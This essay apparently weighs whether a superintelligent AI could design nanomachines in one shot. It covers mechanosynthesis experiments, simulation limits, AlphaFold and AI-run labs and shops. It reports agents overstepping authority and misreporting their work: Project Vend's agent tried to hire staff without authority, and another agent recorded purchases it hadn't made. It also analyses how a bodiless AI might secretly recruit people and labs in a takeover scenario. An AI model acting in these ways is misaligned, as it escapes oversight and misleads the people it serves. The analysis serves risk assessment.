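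After ten months on diamond, the Nottingham group had a few blurred images and had not moved an atom. Moriarty told titotal that the last few atoms of the microscope's very fine scanning tip often went out of place. On silicon, a gentle push into the surface or a pulse of voltage usually restores them. Diamond is too hard for that, so the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. He said good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The group did much better after switching to silicon, where it used mechanical force to flip surface atoms back and forth between two positions, but it did not deposit any atoms.

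None of these difficulties appeared in the project's calculations of the ideal tip. The difficulties are weak evidence about whether diamond machinery is possible, because the group never got far enough to test the reaction.

When titotal asked in 2023 about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said it was a very long way off. Researchers had been moving single atoms since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon, but nobody had used a probe to assemble "even a rudimentary 3D structure". Routinely picking up an atom and putting it down again was much harder than sliding it along a surface. titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead".

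### Silicon in 2025 and 2026

The research revived on silicon. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and a banknote printer, has published a series of experiments with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. The company inverts the usual microscope setup by moving a flat silicon chip above many identical molecules standing on a surface. These molecules replace the usual single sharp tip, whose exact structure is unknown. Each molecule is both a probe for imaging the chip and a tool that reacts with it.

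In the first of these experiments, the company's researchers removed single hydrogen atoms from chosen places on silicon in 27 of 28 attempts, according to the *Mechanosynthesis* article. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then achieved the Nottingham group's goal on a different material, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026). They prepared two reactive spots on the silicon, pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against them with the voltage at zero, and pulled it away. The carbon stayed on the silicon in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also arranged nine pairs in an X and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding one pair to another.

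The "sticky fingers" problem, then, did not stop the tool from releasing the carbon. This is surprising because Cowie and colleagues calculated the carbon's bond to the tool at 5.20 eV and its bond to the silicon at 5.14 eV, so if anything the carbon should have stayed on the tool. The experiment shows that comparing energies before and after can be a poor guide to which bond breaks. It doesn't settle which simulation of the diamond tip was correct, because both the tool and the surface were different.

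The preparation of the surface mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon and deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). The tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then redesigned it to remove silicon on purpose, replacing its germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never left any carbon behind. A hundred of those attempts were at 77 kelvin (about −196°C), much warmer than the 4 kelvin that the other experiments needed.

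The cryonics newsletter concludes that Smalley's fat and sticky fingers problems have turned out to be design problems. That seems fair for sticky fingers, at least for these reactions. The fat fingers problem has been tested only in easy conditions, because a flat surface leaves a tool plenty of room. Cowie and colleagues succeeded in 84% of their 32 attempts to finish a four-atom chain right beside another one, and one explanation they offer for the failures is that the tool bonded to the neighbouring chain. With so few attempts, the lower rate could be chance, but the inside of a machine would be far more crowded.

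Small error rates also add up, as the National Research Council had warned. The four steps that produce two adjacent chains succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so if failures are independent, about 70% of attempts at the whole eight-atom pattern would succeed. Drexler's planetary gear has about 3,500 atoms, so placing them two at a time would take about 1,750 steps. The tool could fail only about once in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of making a perfect gear. Even 163 successes in a row can't demonstrate that reliability, since they are compatible with a failure rate of around 2%. Correcting mistakes would allow a higher failure rate, and Blue and colleagues have taken a first step by detecting and removing a stray silicon atom.

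A self-replicating builder would need much more. Each tool delivers its cargo once, and the researchers then move to a fresh molecule, which chemists have made by ordinary methods. The longest carbon chain has four atoms. All the work takes place in an extreme vacuum, inside a microscope that cannot make any of its own parts. In gene-h's Hacker News thread (2026) about the carbon paper, a commenter signing as jeremybarton, the name of one of the paper's authors, considered the basic scientific question answered and scale the next problem: "We need LOTS of manipulators." He added that people are not very good at making them in large numbers.

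AI may take over the operators' work before it solves that problem. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. Automation can keep a probe running overnight, but it doesn't increase the number of probes.

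### Devices made of DNA and protein

Researchers who work with biological molecules can make trillions of copies at once, because the molecules assemble themselves when the ingredients are mixed in a test tube. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA pin parts of a long strand together so that it folds into a shape the designer has chosen. titotal lists spheres, cubes and flasks made this way, as well as a DNA device that targeted tumours in mice. Protein designers have used computers to produce an axle and a ring that fit together, though nothing drove the ring to turn in one direction.

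Chemists have made small machines from other molecules too, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it to another site and releases it. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive the arm, so this isn't mechanosynthesis. Other groups have built "nanocars" with buckyballs for wheels. The fastest reach 300 nanometres an hour and would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

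Researchers have made far more of these devices than CBN has made of its own, and some are much larger and more complicated, but they are no closer to copying themselves. A DNA box cannot make DNA, so people have to synthesise the strands for every batch. A bacterium can make copies of a designed protein if researchers insert the gene for it, but it does so with machinery that nobody designed. These devices are also made of the soft materials that Drexler hoped to leave behind.

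Drexler nevertheless favours starting with biological molecules. A review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists him among the supporters of this "soft" route, along with Richard Jones, a physicist and well-known critic of his designs. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the "hard" route, which uses scanning probes. The jeremybarton comment proposes combining the two routes by using proteins, DNA origami and small electronics to make many crude manipulators, which would then build better ones. This is close to what Drexler suggested in 1981 and to the first step in Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers have designed the proteins and folded the DNA, but no device made from either has yet built a machine more precise than itself.

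## How much could be designed without experiments

CBN's researchers pressed tools against silicon and looked at the result to learn which ones leave carbon on it. An AI with only a data connection could not do that itself. Yudkowsky's argument requires such an AI to get its design right with few experiments or none. Its ability to do this depends on how much it can learn from existing data, how much it can calculate, and how many small mistakes its design can tolerate.

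### What existing data can reveal

A yes-or-no answer can at best be expected to halve the remaining possibilities (or their total probability, if some are more likely than others), so it gives at most one bit of information. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find one item among 1,024, and 20 are enough for one among a million.

Cells build proteins from 20 main kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 units can have any of 20^100 sequences, a number with 131 digits. Specifying one of them takes 100 × log₂(20), or about 432 bits of information. That is 54 bytes, about the size of a short sentence in a text file, while one uncompressed frame from a basic webcam holds more than seven million bits. A designer would rarely need one particular sequence. If one in every 10^20 worked, about 66 bits would be enough to find one.

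Most yes-or-no experiments yield much less than one bit of information. If a designer expects a test to fail 99 times in 100, the result provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always what they expected. About a dozen such tests provide as much information as one that is equally likely to pass or fail. A better thinker could therefore learn more from the same number of tests by choosing them well.

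In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would learn far more from its observations than any human scientist does. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and people realise that they are receiving a kind of picture about four million bits long. They have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. After the third picture, their physicists understand much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space. The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent, and humanity eventually tricks them, gets onto their internet and builds nanotechnology in their world. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling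 apple".

In 2023 titotal wrote an essay about that claim. From three frames, an AI could learn quite a lot, including that objects exist, that they occupy three dimensions and that they can speed up. But the 21st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 20, and the video doesn't show the crucial fact that objects attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. An AI that watched them fall side by side would see no attraction, and the simplest explanation would be that there isn't any. To measure a force of this kind in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. At the end of the essay, titotal admits that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics,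 made by software that doesn't include a theory of gravitation, so nobody could have deduced relativity from them.

This attacked a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He thought the AI would consider relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's. A mind that tried every simple set of equations would presumably find relativity, but an engineer would still need to know which hypothesis was true.

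An AI with internet access could look relativity up, and titotal accepts that no real AI would be as short of facts as the one in the example. The part of the essay that applies to nanotechnology rests on a principle Yudkowsky had stated himself, that a bit gives no information about anything with which it is entirely uncorrelated. No amount of thinking, for example, will tell someone how a coin landed in the next room. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms in a molecule, and anyone can read them online, but someone has to observe which atoms sit at the end of a particular probe or how often a certain surface has a flaw. The Nottingham group had this kind of trouble with diamond.

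Even the people in Yudkowsky's story relied on the results of experiments they could not do, which they got from the senders' physics papers. They also had half a billion years to think during three of the senders' days. That makes them about 60 billion times faster than the senders, compared with the millionfold speed-up in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

### What a computer can calculate

If the laws are known, an AI might calculate the missing details. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in atoms and molecules, Schrödinger's, since 1926, but it is hard to solve. Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to allow for every possible arrangement of all of them together. Suppose a programmer divides space into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction. One electron then has 10^3 possible positions, and N electrons have 10^(3N) possible arrangements. One sodium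 atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total and therefore 10^84 arrangements, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store an answer that long, and each further electron makes it a thousand times longer.

Chemists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy to save time. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of the electrons and relies on an estimate of how they affect one another. Its cost typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes a calculation 2^3 = 8 times as expensive. Many chemists check their results on small molecules against a form of coupled-cluster theory, which is much more accurate. Its cost grows with the seventh power, so doubling the atoms makes it 2^7 = 128 times as expensive. If each method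 took a minute for ten atoms, larger calculations would take this long:

| Atoms | Cubic scaling | Seventh-power scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20 | 8 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 100 | about 17 hours | 19 years |
| 3,500 (Drexler's planetary gear) | about 80 years | over a trillion years |

The number of atoms these methods can handle grows much more slowly than computing power. With a million times as much power, the cubic method could handle 100 times as many atoms in the same time, and the seventh-power method only about seven times as many. Each of these calculations also covers only a single snapshot. To follow a molecule as it moves, a program usually advances it by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so simulating one millionth of a second takes about a billion steps.

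The methods that need less computing power can make errors that matter for small machinery. Simple versions of DFT largely miss the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which affects how parts slide and stick, although chemists have developed corrections for it. In the dispute over the Nanofactory Collaboration's germanium tool, two simulations gave conflicting results on whether the tool would leave its carbon behind.

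Machine learning has moved these limits a long way. Researchers run many slow calculations, then train a model on the results to predict those for new molecules. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 collection contains more than 100 million DFT calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, and models trained on it can run about 10,000 times faster than DFT. Their computing time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so a structure the size of Drexler's gear is now an easy calculation. However, a model trained on DFT also reproduces its errors. Microsoft's Skala, introduced in 2025, addresses those errors with a learned replacement for the part of DFT that chemists have to estimate. For the energies of small molecules, it came close to the accuracy of the slower methods with about as much computation as ordinary DFT.

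Models of this kind are most reliable for molecules that resemble those they were trained on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest scientific breakthroughs from AI cluster in subjects with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in those with the most sophisticated physics. Highly reactive fragments pressed together in a vacuum probably differ greatly from most of the training examples. An AI could build several models that all fit the published measurements but predict different behavior for a machine nobody has built. Some of those measurements will also be wrong, and the AI would have to guess which.

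A superintelligence might find far better approximations than these, but nobody has proved whether they exist for the molecules it would care about.

### Untested parts

Suppose each part of the AI's design has a 99% chance of working. A machine that needs all of its 100 parts to work then has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of working. With 1,000 parts, the chance is about 0.004%. Human engineers have the same problem, and they deal with it by testing parts before putting them together. A one-shot design has to work the first time anybody builds it, without those tests.

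The usual reply is redundancy. If every part has a spare that fails independently, a part and its spare will both fail only once in 10,000 times, and the 100-part machine will work 99% of the time. Engineers also leave safety margins. A bridge that can carry several times its expected load will stand even if the designer was somewhat wrong about the strength of the steel. An AI could do the same, and could prefer parts whose behaviour doesn't depend on anything hard to calculate.

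Spare parts protect better against manufacturing defects than against design mistakes. If the AI is wrong about how a joint behaves, the spare joint will fail too. The AI would need to design a backup that works differently and a way for the machine to switch to it. Safety margins have a similar weakness, because the designer has to know roughly how large the error could be. If an estimate is off by a factor of ten, a threefold margin won't be enough.

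### The dispute over one-shot nanobots

The 2023 forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the fullest argument against a one-shot design. It takes no position on whether non-biological self-copying machines are possible. It argues that an AI may need much less data than people do but still needs some, and that people don't yet know enough about nanomachines for anyone to design one that works the first time. The AI would need good laboratories to do very specific experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed. If this is right, the AI's owners could hold it back for years, provided they wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little.

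The post considers four objections. The first is that engineers already design complicated electronics that work first time. They can do this because their chips behave very predictably when used as specified, but no comparable catalogue of parts exists for nanomachines. The second is that the AI could simulate everything. The post replies that nobody can simulate a large system from the fundamental laws, and that engineers handle many complex systems with rules they got from measurements. The third is that the AI could start with living cells, which already copy themselves. But it would still have to make them communicate and carry out complicated instructions, which would be a huge research project too. The fourth is that the AI could disguise its experiments as harmless ones. The post grants that this could work in the long run, but what the AI most needs to know is specific to nanomachines,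 and it couldn't learn that from experiments on other things.

Several commenters thought the post was too pessimistic about simulation. One pointed out that an AI would need calculations that take a lot of computing power only for its basic building blocks. Chip designers model a single transistor in detail, then leave most of that detail out when they simulate a circuit. The AI could also check a less demanding method against a more demanding one, or against the many measurements already online, such as how water behaves as it heats up. An AI newly loose on the internet could rent or steal a good deal of computing power, but its calculations would have to fit within whatever it could get. A less optimistic commenter overstated this limit by arguing that the AI would need enormous computing power to design nanotechnology and would need nanotechnology to get that power.

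Another commenter argued that people need constant feedback from the world because they make so many reasoning errors, and that a mind that made far fewer could go much further between tests. The commenter quoted Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* on how engineers manage with incomplete knowledge, having built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. But Drexler's example of steel supports the post at least as well. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel in a table rather than calculating it, and the figure in the table comes from pulling a sample in a machine until it broke.

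Yudkowsky replied to the post in the comments. He wrote that the same style of thought would have led people in 2008 to consider it incredibly unlikely that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that people told him so at the time. He had thought protein folding was the hardest step on the path to nanotechnology, and had claimed only that an AI could solve special cases by choosing proteins that fold in especially predictable ways. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later solved protein folding for natural proteins in general.

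### AlphaFold and designed proteins

AlphaFold is a good answer to sceptics who assume that a useful prediction must be hard to get whenever the exact calculation is hard. It predicts a protein's final shape from patterns in known proteins, often in minutes, without simulating the whole folding process. It was reasonable to think that simulation would be necessary, because a protein chain could take an astronomical number of shapes and the forces that hold it together are weak and finely balanced. Useful answers to other problems in chemistry could well be easier to get than exact ones too.

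However, AlphaFold 2 learned those patterns from laboratory results. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which biologists have been sending their results since 1971. Duraisamy writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that working out one structure could once take an entire doctorate, and estimates that the data took around 100,000 years of doctoral work. Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, thinks AI weather forecasting is similar because it followed more than 50 years of work on simulations and on combining readings from many sensors. Nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists for stiff molecular machinery. The CBN experiments come to several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions.

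AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can make further experiments unnecessary when people have already done many of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about machines that nobody has built. One commenter on the one-shot post also thought that Yudkowsky overstated AlphaFold's significance, because AlphaFold 2 still had a significant error rate, did worse on long loops, and could not predict how proteins fold when they interact. Part of this criticism is now out of date. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another, with DNA and with drug molecules, though it also makes mistakes.

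Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a designer can choose proteins that are easy to predict, and the evidence has since moved strongly in his favour. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Designing a new protein to do this used to mean testing thousands of candidates to find a few that bound. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProteo system had succeeded on seven target proteins, including VEGF-A, which is involved in cancer and complications of diabetes. Between 9% and 88% of the designs bound, depending on the target. BindCraft, an open-source program published in 2025, had an average success rate of about 46%. Antibodies are harder to design, but in the same year the company Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies from its Chai-2 system bound their targets.

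At rates like these, an AI would have a good chance of getting a single binding protein in one round of testing. If each design had a 46% chance and the results were independent, a batch of ten would contain at least one success 99.8% of the time. But the results are far from independent, because some targets are hard and extra attempts at them tend to fail too. Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibodies against each of 52 targets. With a 16% success rate and independent results, 20 attempts would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets, but Chai-2 succeeded for only half of them. AlphaProteo produced nothing that worked against TNF-alpha, a protein that several arthritis drugs block.

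A machine would also need its parts to work together. If it had ten different proteins, each with a 46% chance of working, all ten would work about once in 2,400 attempts. A laboratory avoids this problem by making several versions of each protein, testing them and keeping the good ones, but a one-shot design can't do that. Binding to a target is also a modest achievement for a protein compared with moving, carrying a load or assembling something else. Even a protein that binds its target well may be useless as a drug, and its makers find this out only by testing it in living things.

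### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on a perfect first attempt. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 1.2 hours, so it is only 2.5 times faster. Instant travel would make it only three times faster.

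Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it goes faster. If a fraction f of the job goes S times faster, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times faster, which can't exceed 1/(1 − f) however large S is. Applying the law to research, Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which would allow progress up to ten times as fast. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, because companies also have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets, and the limit is then about 1.4 times. If waiting for experiments made up a tenth of the 60 years that titotal expected nanofactories to take, infinitely fast thinking would still leave six years.

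The weak point in this calculation is that it treats f as fixed. Duraisamy concedes that f can change, and Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on this. A better thinker may realise that old data already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It may run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results. Sometimes it can skip the test by listing its ten best guesses and building a device that works whichever of them is right. Their example is the GPS satellites, which had one clock program that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

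People prepare more carefully when experiments are expensive. Programmers, who can test things easily, write software that doesn't quite work and then fix it. Engineers who build space probes take great care to get them right before launch, and include general-purpose instruments so that they can try new ideas from Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to behave like the probe engineers. But those engineers spend years testing components on the ground, and they have tried out nearly everything in a probe before its only launch.

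Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept finding ways around its bottlenecks. It finished in 13 years instead of 15 and cost $300 million less than the $3 billion expected, which are fairly modest savings for so much ingenuity. More impressively, the researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. If nanotechnology went the same way, an AI might make slow progress for a long time and then finish very quickly.

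Both sides of the argument cite Einstein. Physicists first tested general relativity on new data during an eclipse in 1919, but Yudkowsky and Soares think careful people didn't need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Titotal thinks the same drift shows how much Einstein's theory owes to observation, since astronomers needed centuries of extremely precise measurements to detect it. The two views are compatible. Einstein could do without a new experiment because other people had already made the measurements he needed. An AI designing nanomachines would be in the same position only if researchers had already published the measurements it needed, perhaps without noticing what followed from them.

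### Proofs and laboratory tests

Mathematics is the field where researchers can get furthest by thinking alone. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that AI has solved several open problems in mathematics but has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology nearly as much. This is partly because a program such as Lean can check a proof step by step against formal rules, whereas researchers have to make a new protein and test it in a living system to check what it does.

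Easy checking matters as much here as clever thinking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automatic verification in languages like Lean removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and that other sciences will have to address their own bottlenecks before they can speed up similarly. Some of these are administrative, and in medicine AI might help to find suitable patients for a clinical trial more quickly. But the patients would still have to take the drug, and the researchers would still have to wait to see its effects.

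In much of science, AI now seems to be producing ideas faster than people can test them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. According to Hall, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

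The survey records scientists' impressions, and it may overrepresent frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels. Other evidence is consistent with it, though. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Even so, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the academic scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often by helping them finish research tasks faster. But more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing, which don't involve a laboratory.

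One would expect a growing backlog of tests if AI sped up thinking without speeding up experiments much. The backlog doesn't prove that all the tests are necessary. Many of the hypotheses are presumably wrong, and a superintelligence might discard some without a test because they conflict with published results. It would still need somebody to test the rest and send back the results.

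## People, laboratories and robots as substitutes for hands

An AI without a body would need people or machines to run physical tests for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think such help would be easy to find. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they suggest that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", and no robots. It could also use laboratories that take customer orders, laboratories run by software, or general-purpose robots. In 2025 and 2026, people let AI systems try most of these options on harmless tasks, which provided some evidence of how well they work.

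### Volunteers and employees

In May 2025 four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They were part of the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models pursue a goal for about two hours a day, each with its own computer and internet access. The agents wrote the story, made slides and a sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter, where one of them also found a volunteer to host it. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people met in a San Francisco park on 18 June, heard the story and voted on its turning points.

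People did much of the work that the agents couldn't. The agents couldn't make phone calls, and most of them failed the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, so people in the group chat offered to ring venues and coached the agents through the puzzles. One agent made up a budget, and another negotiated with a venue before learning that it cost $7,500. After 20 days the organisers asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The agents later spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that had never existed, although several people told them it wasn't real.

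The host, Larissa Schiavo, filled some of the remaining gaps herself. She recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she decided to go to the park without confirmation from the agents, taking a laptop and her own satellite internet link. The slides reached her 22 minutes before she was due there. She could rescue a poor plan because she knew its purpose. A helper who doesn't know a job's purpose can't do that, which is a problem for any plan that depends on secrecy.

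A language model can also get people to act by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But turning up takes little time and no skill, and most people expect to be paid for longer tasks.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first attempt went badly enough that Anthropic concluded it would not hire the agent for the job. Newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks, and the business spread to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also checked purchases, because Anthropic had deliberately given the agent no way to pay.

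Staff caught some of its other mistakes too, because they read its messages and recognized the problems. After a report of shoplifting, the agent began negotiating to hire an employee as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum. Another employee stopped it from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a type of contract that a 1958 US law bans.

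Anthropic's partner in the project, the start-up Andon Labs, has since put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and prices, commissioned a mural, and hired staff by posting job listings and interviewing applicants by phone. blooloop, a news site for the attractions industry, quotes Andon Labs as saying that general-purpose robots weren't ready, so gig workers built the shop and employees run it.

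Luna has been a mediocre manager. SFist (2026) reports that it had the shop ready for opening day but hadn't scheduled anybody to work there. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna gave warnings and extra training for months without enforcing the attendance policy it had written, because it had lost track of the policy. People at Andon Labs asked it to search its records, then reviewed and carried out its recommendation to dismiss the worker, since Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop.

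Andon Labs also has an AI-managed café in Sweden, which passed an inspection by the country's labour authorities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 journalists asked another of the company's agents to buy supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests came in at once. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Andon Labs's co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agents do best in simple businesses, and he doubted people could run a vending machine much better.

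An AI with money can therefore pay strangers to do ordinary work, at least when a company supports it. In the shops, people provided the money and the premises and took legal responsibility for the staff. The agents also worked openly, so anyone who was puzzled could ask. These cases are much weaker evidence of what an AI could do if it had to arrange everything itself and keep its purpose secret.

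### Whether instructions can replace training

Laboratory work takes more practice than serving customers or stocking shelves, which most people can do after a short introduction. The fourth premise is much easier to satisfy if an AI can talk an untrained person through the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted a set of biology procedures in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the best chatbots of the time and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main sequence of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists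 and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers pooled the results of all the procedures and estimated that chatbots made success in a typical procedure about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to get further before getting stuck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

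AI helps novices much more with problems they can solve on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The difference between the two studies suggests that people in the laboratory lacked practical skill rather than knowledge.

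The trial used models that are now well out of date, and its participants had to decide for themselves what to ask. It didn't test anything like a superintelligence that watches through a camera and corrects each movement, which might do far better. But if coaching turns out to be a poor substitute for practice, the AI needs people who are already trained. There are far fewer of them, and they are better than most people at recognising what they are making.

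### Laboratories that take orders

An AI could avoid the training problem by sending its work to a laboratory whose staff already know how to do it. Companies routinely make DNA and proteins to customers' designs, and some will run whole experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a service that lets scientists submit an experiment from anywhere, receive a cost estimate and have machines carry it out. At a demonstration in February 2026, conference visitors suggested experiments in plain language, and the laboratory was running dozens at once that afternoon.

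Of the four substitutes, ordering work from a commercial laboratory comes closest to the deliveries in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. The customer supplies only information and money, and the company's employees need to know how to make the product but not what it will eventually do. A laboratory can offer a service at a fixed price because it has done similar work many times, which isn't yet true of mechanosynthesis. CBN's experiments with carbon on silicon depend on an unusual microscope and on researchers who have spent years learning to use it, so an AI that wanted something similar would be asking for a research partnership rather than placing an order.

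A company can also turn a customer away. Many firms that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. The law on these checks varies between countries and is still changing. The US government has mostly relied on guidance and on conditions for research funding, Britain has published guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the checks a legal duty. The checks are meant to prevent the misuse of biology, but they would also give a company a chance to ask who the customer is when a bodiless AI places an order. A person or company could also ask when the AI pays, agrees to a contract or gives a delivery address, where somebody has to be willing to accept the parcel and do the next step.

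### Laboratories that software runs

In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the largest public test of this approach with a general language model. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without growing living cells. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a commercial laboratory in Boston, where robotic arms and tracks move plates of tiny samples between machines. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, the machines prepared them and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. Separate software rejected any design the machines couldn't physically carry out.

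After six rounds, the best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published cost of $698. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over six months. (OpenAI's announcement gives totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.) No human team could have mixed and measured so many by hand in that time.

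People prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. When samples that should have matched gave very different results in the first round, laboratory staff changed several stock solutions and tested them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, if these were on sale, and improved two of the main ingredients themselves after the third round. Performance jumped in the next round, but by then GPT-5 had gained access to the internet and to the paper reporting the previous record, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was due to GPT-5 itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the work still needs experienced operators.

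Smaller projects have had similar results. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that set up and supervised a five-day chemistry campaign, leaving a conventional statistical program to choose most of the experiments. The yield rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. The campaign used much less starting material than one that people directed, and it cost less even with the considerable expense of running the language model. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent decided which samples to measure and interpreted the results within limits that people had set. Chemists confirmed its readings, including its judgements about which experiments had failed. In a simulation based on stored data, it found the best reaction conditions at about the seventh measurement, while a random order would have taken 14.5 on average.

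All three projects improved known processes on equipment that people had already built for similar work. An AI developing nanotechnology would often need experiments that no existing machine was set up to do. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State (PNNL, 2026) reports that even on an automated system, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps for one experiment. PNNL's AutoLabs agent now quickly translates a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert to work with it.

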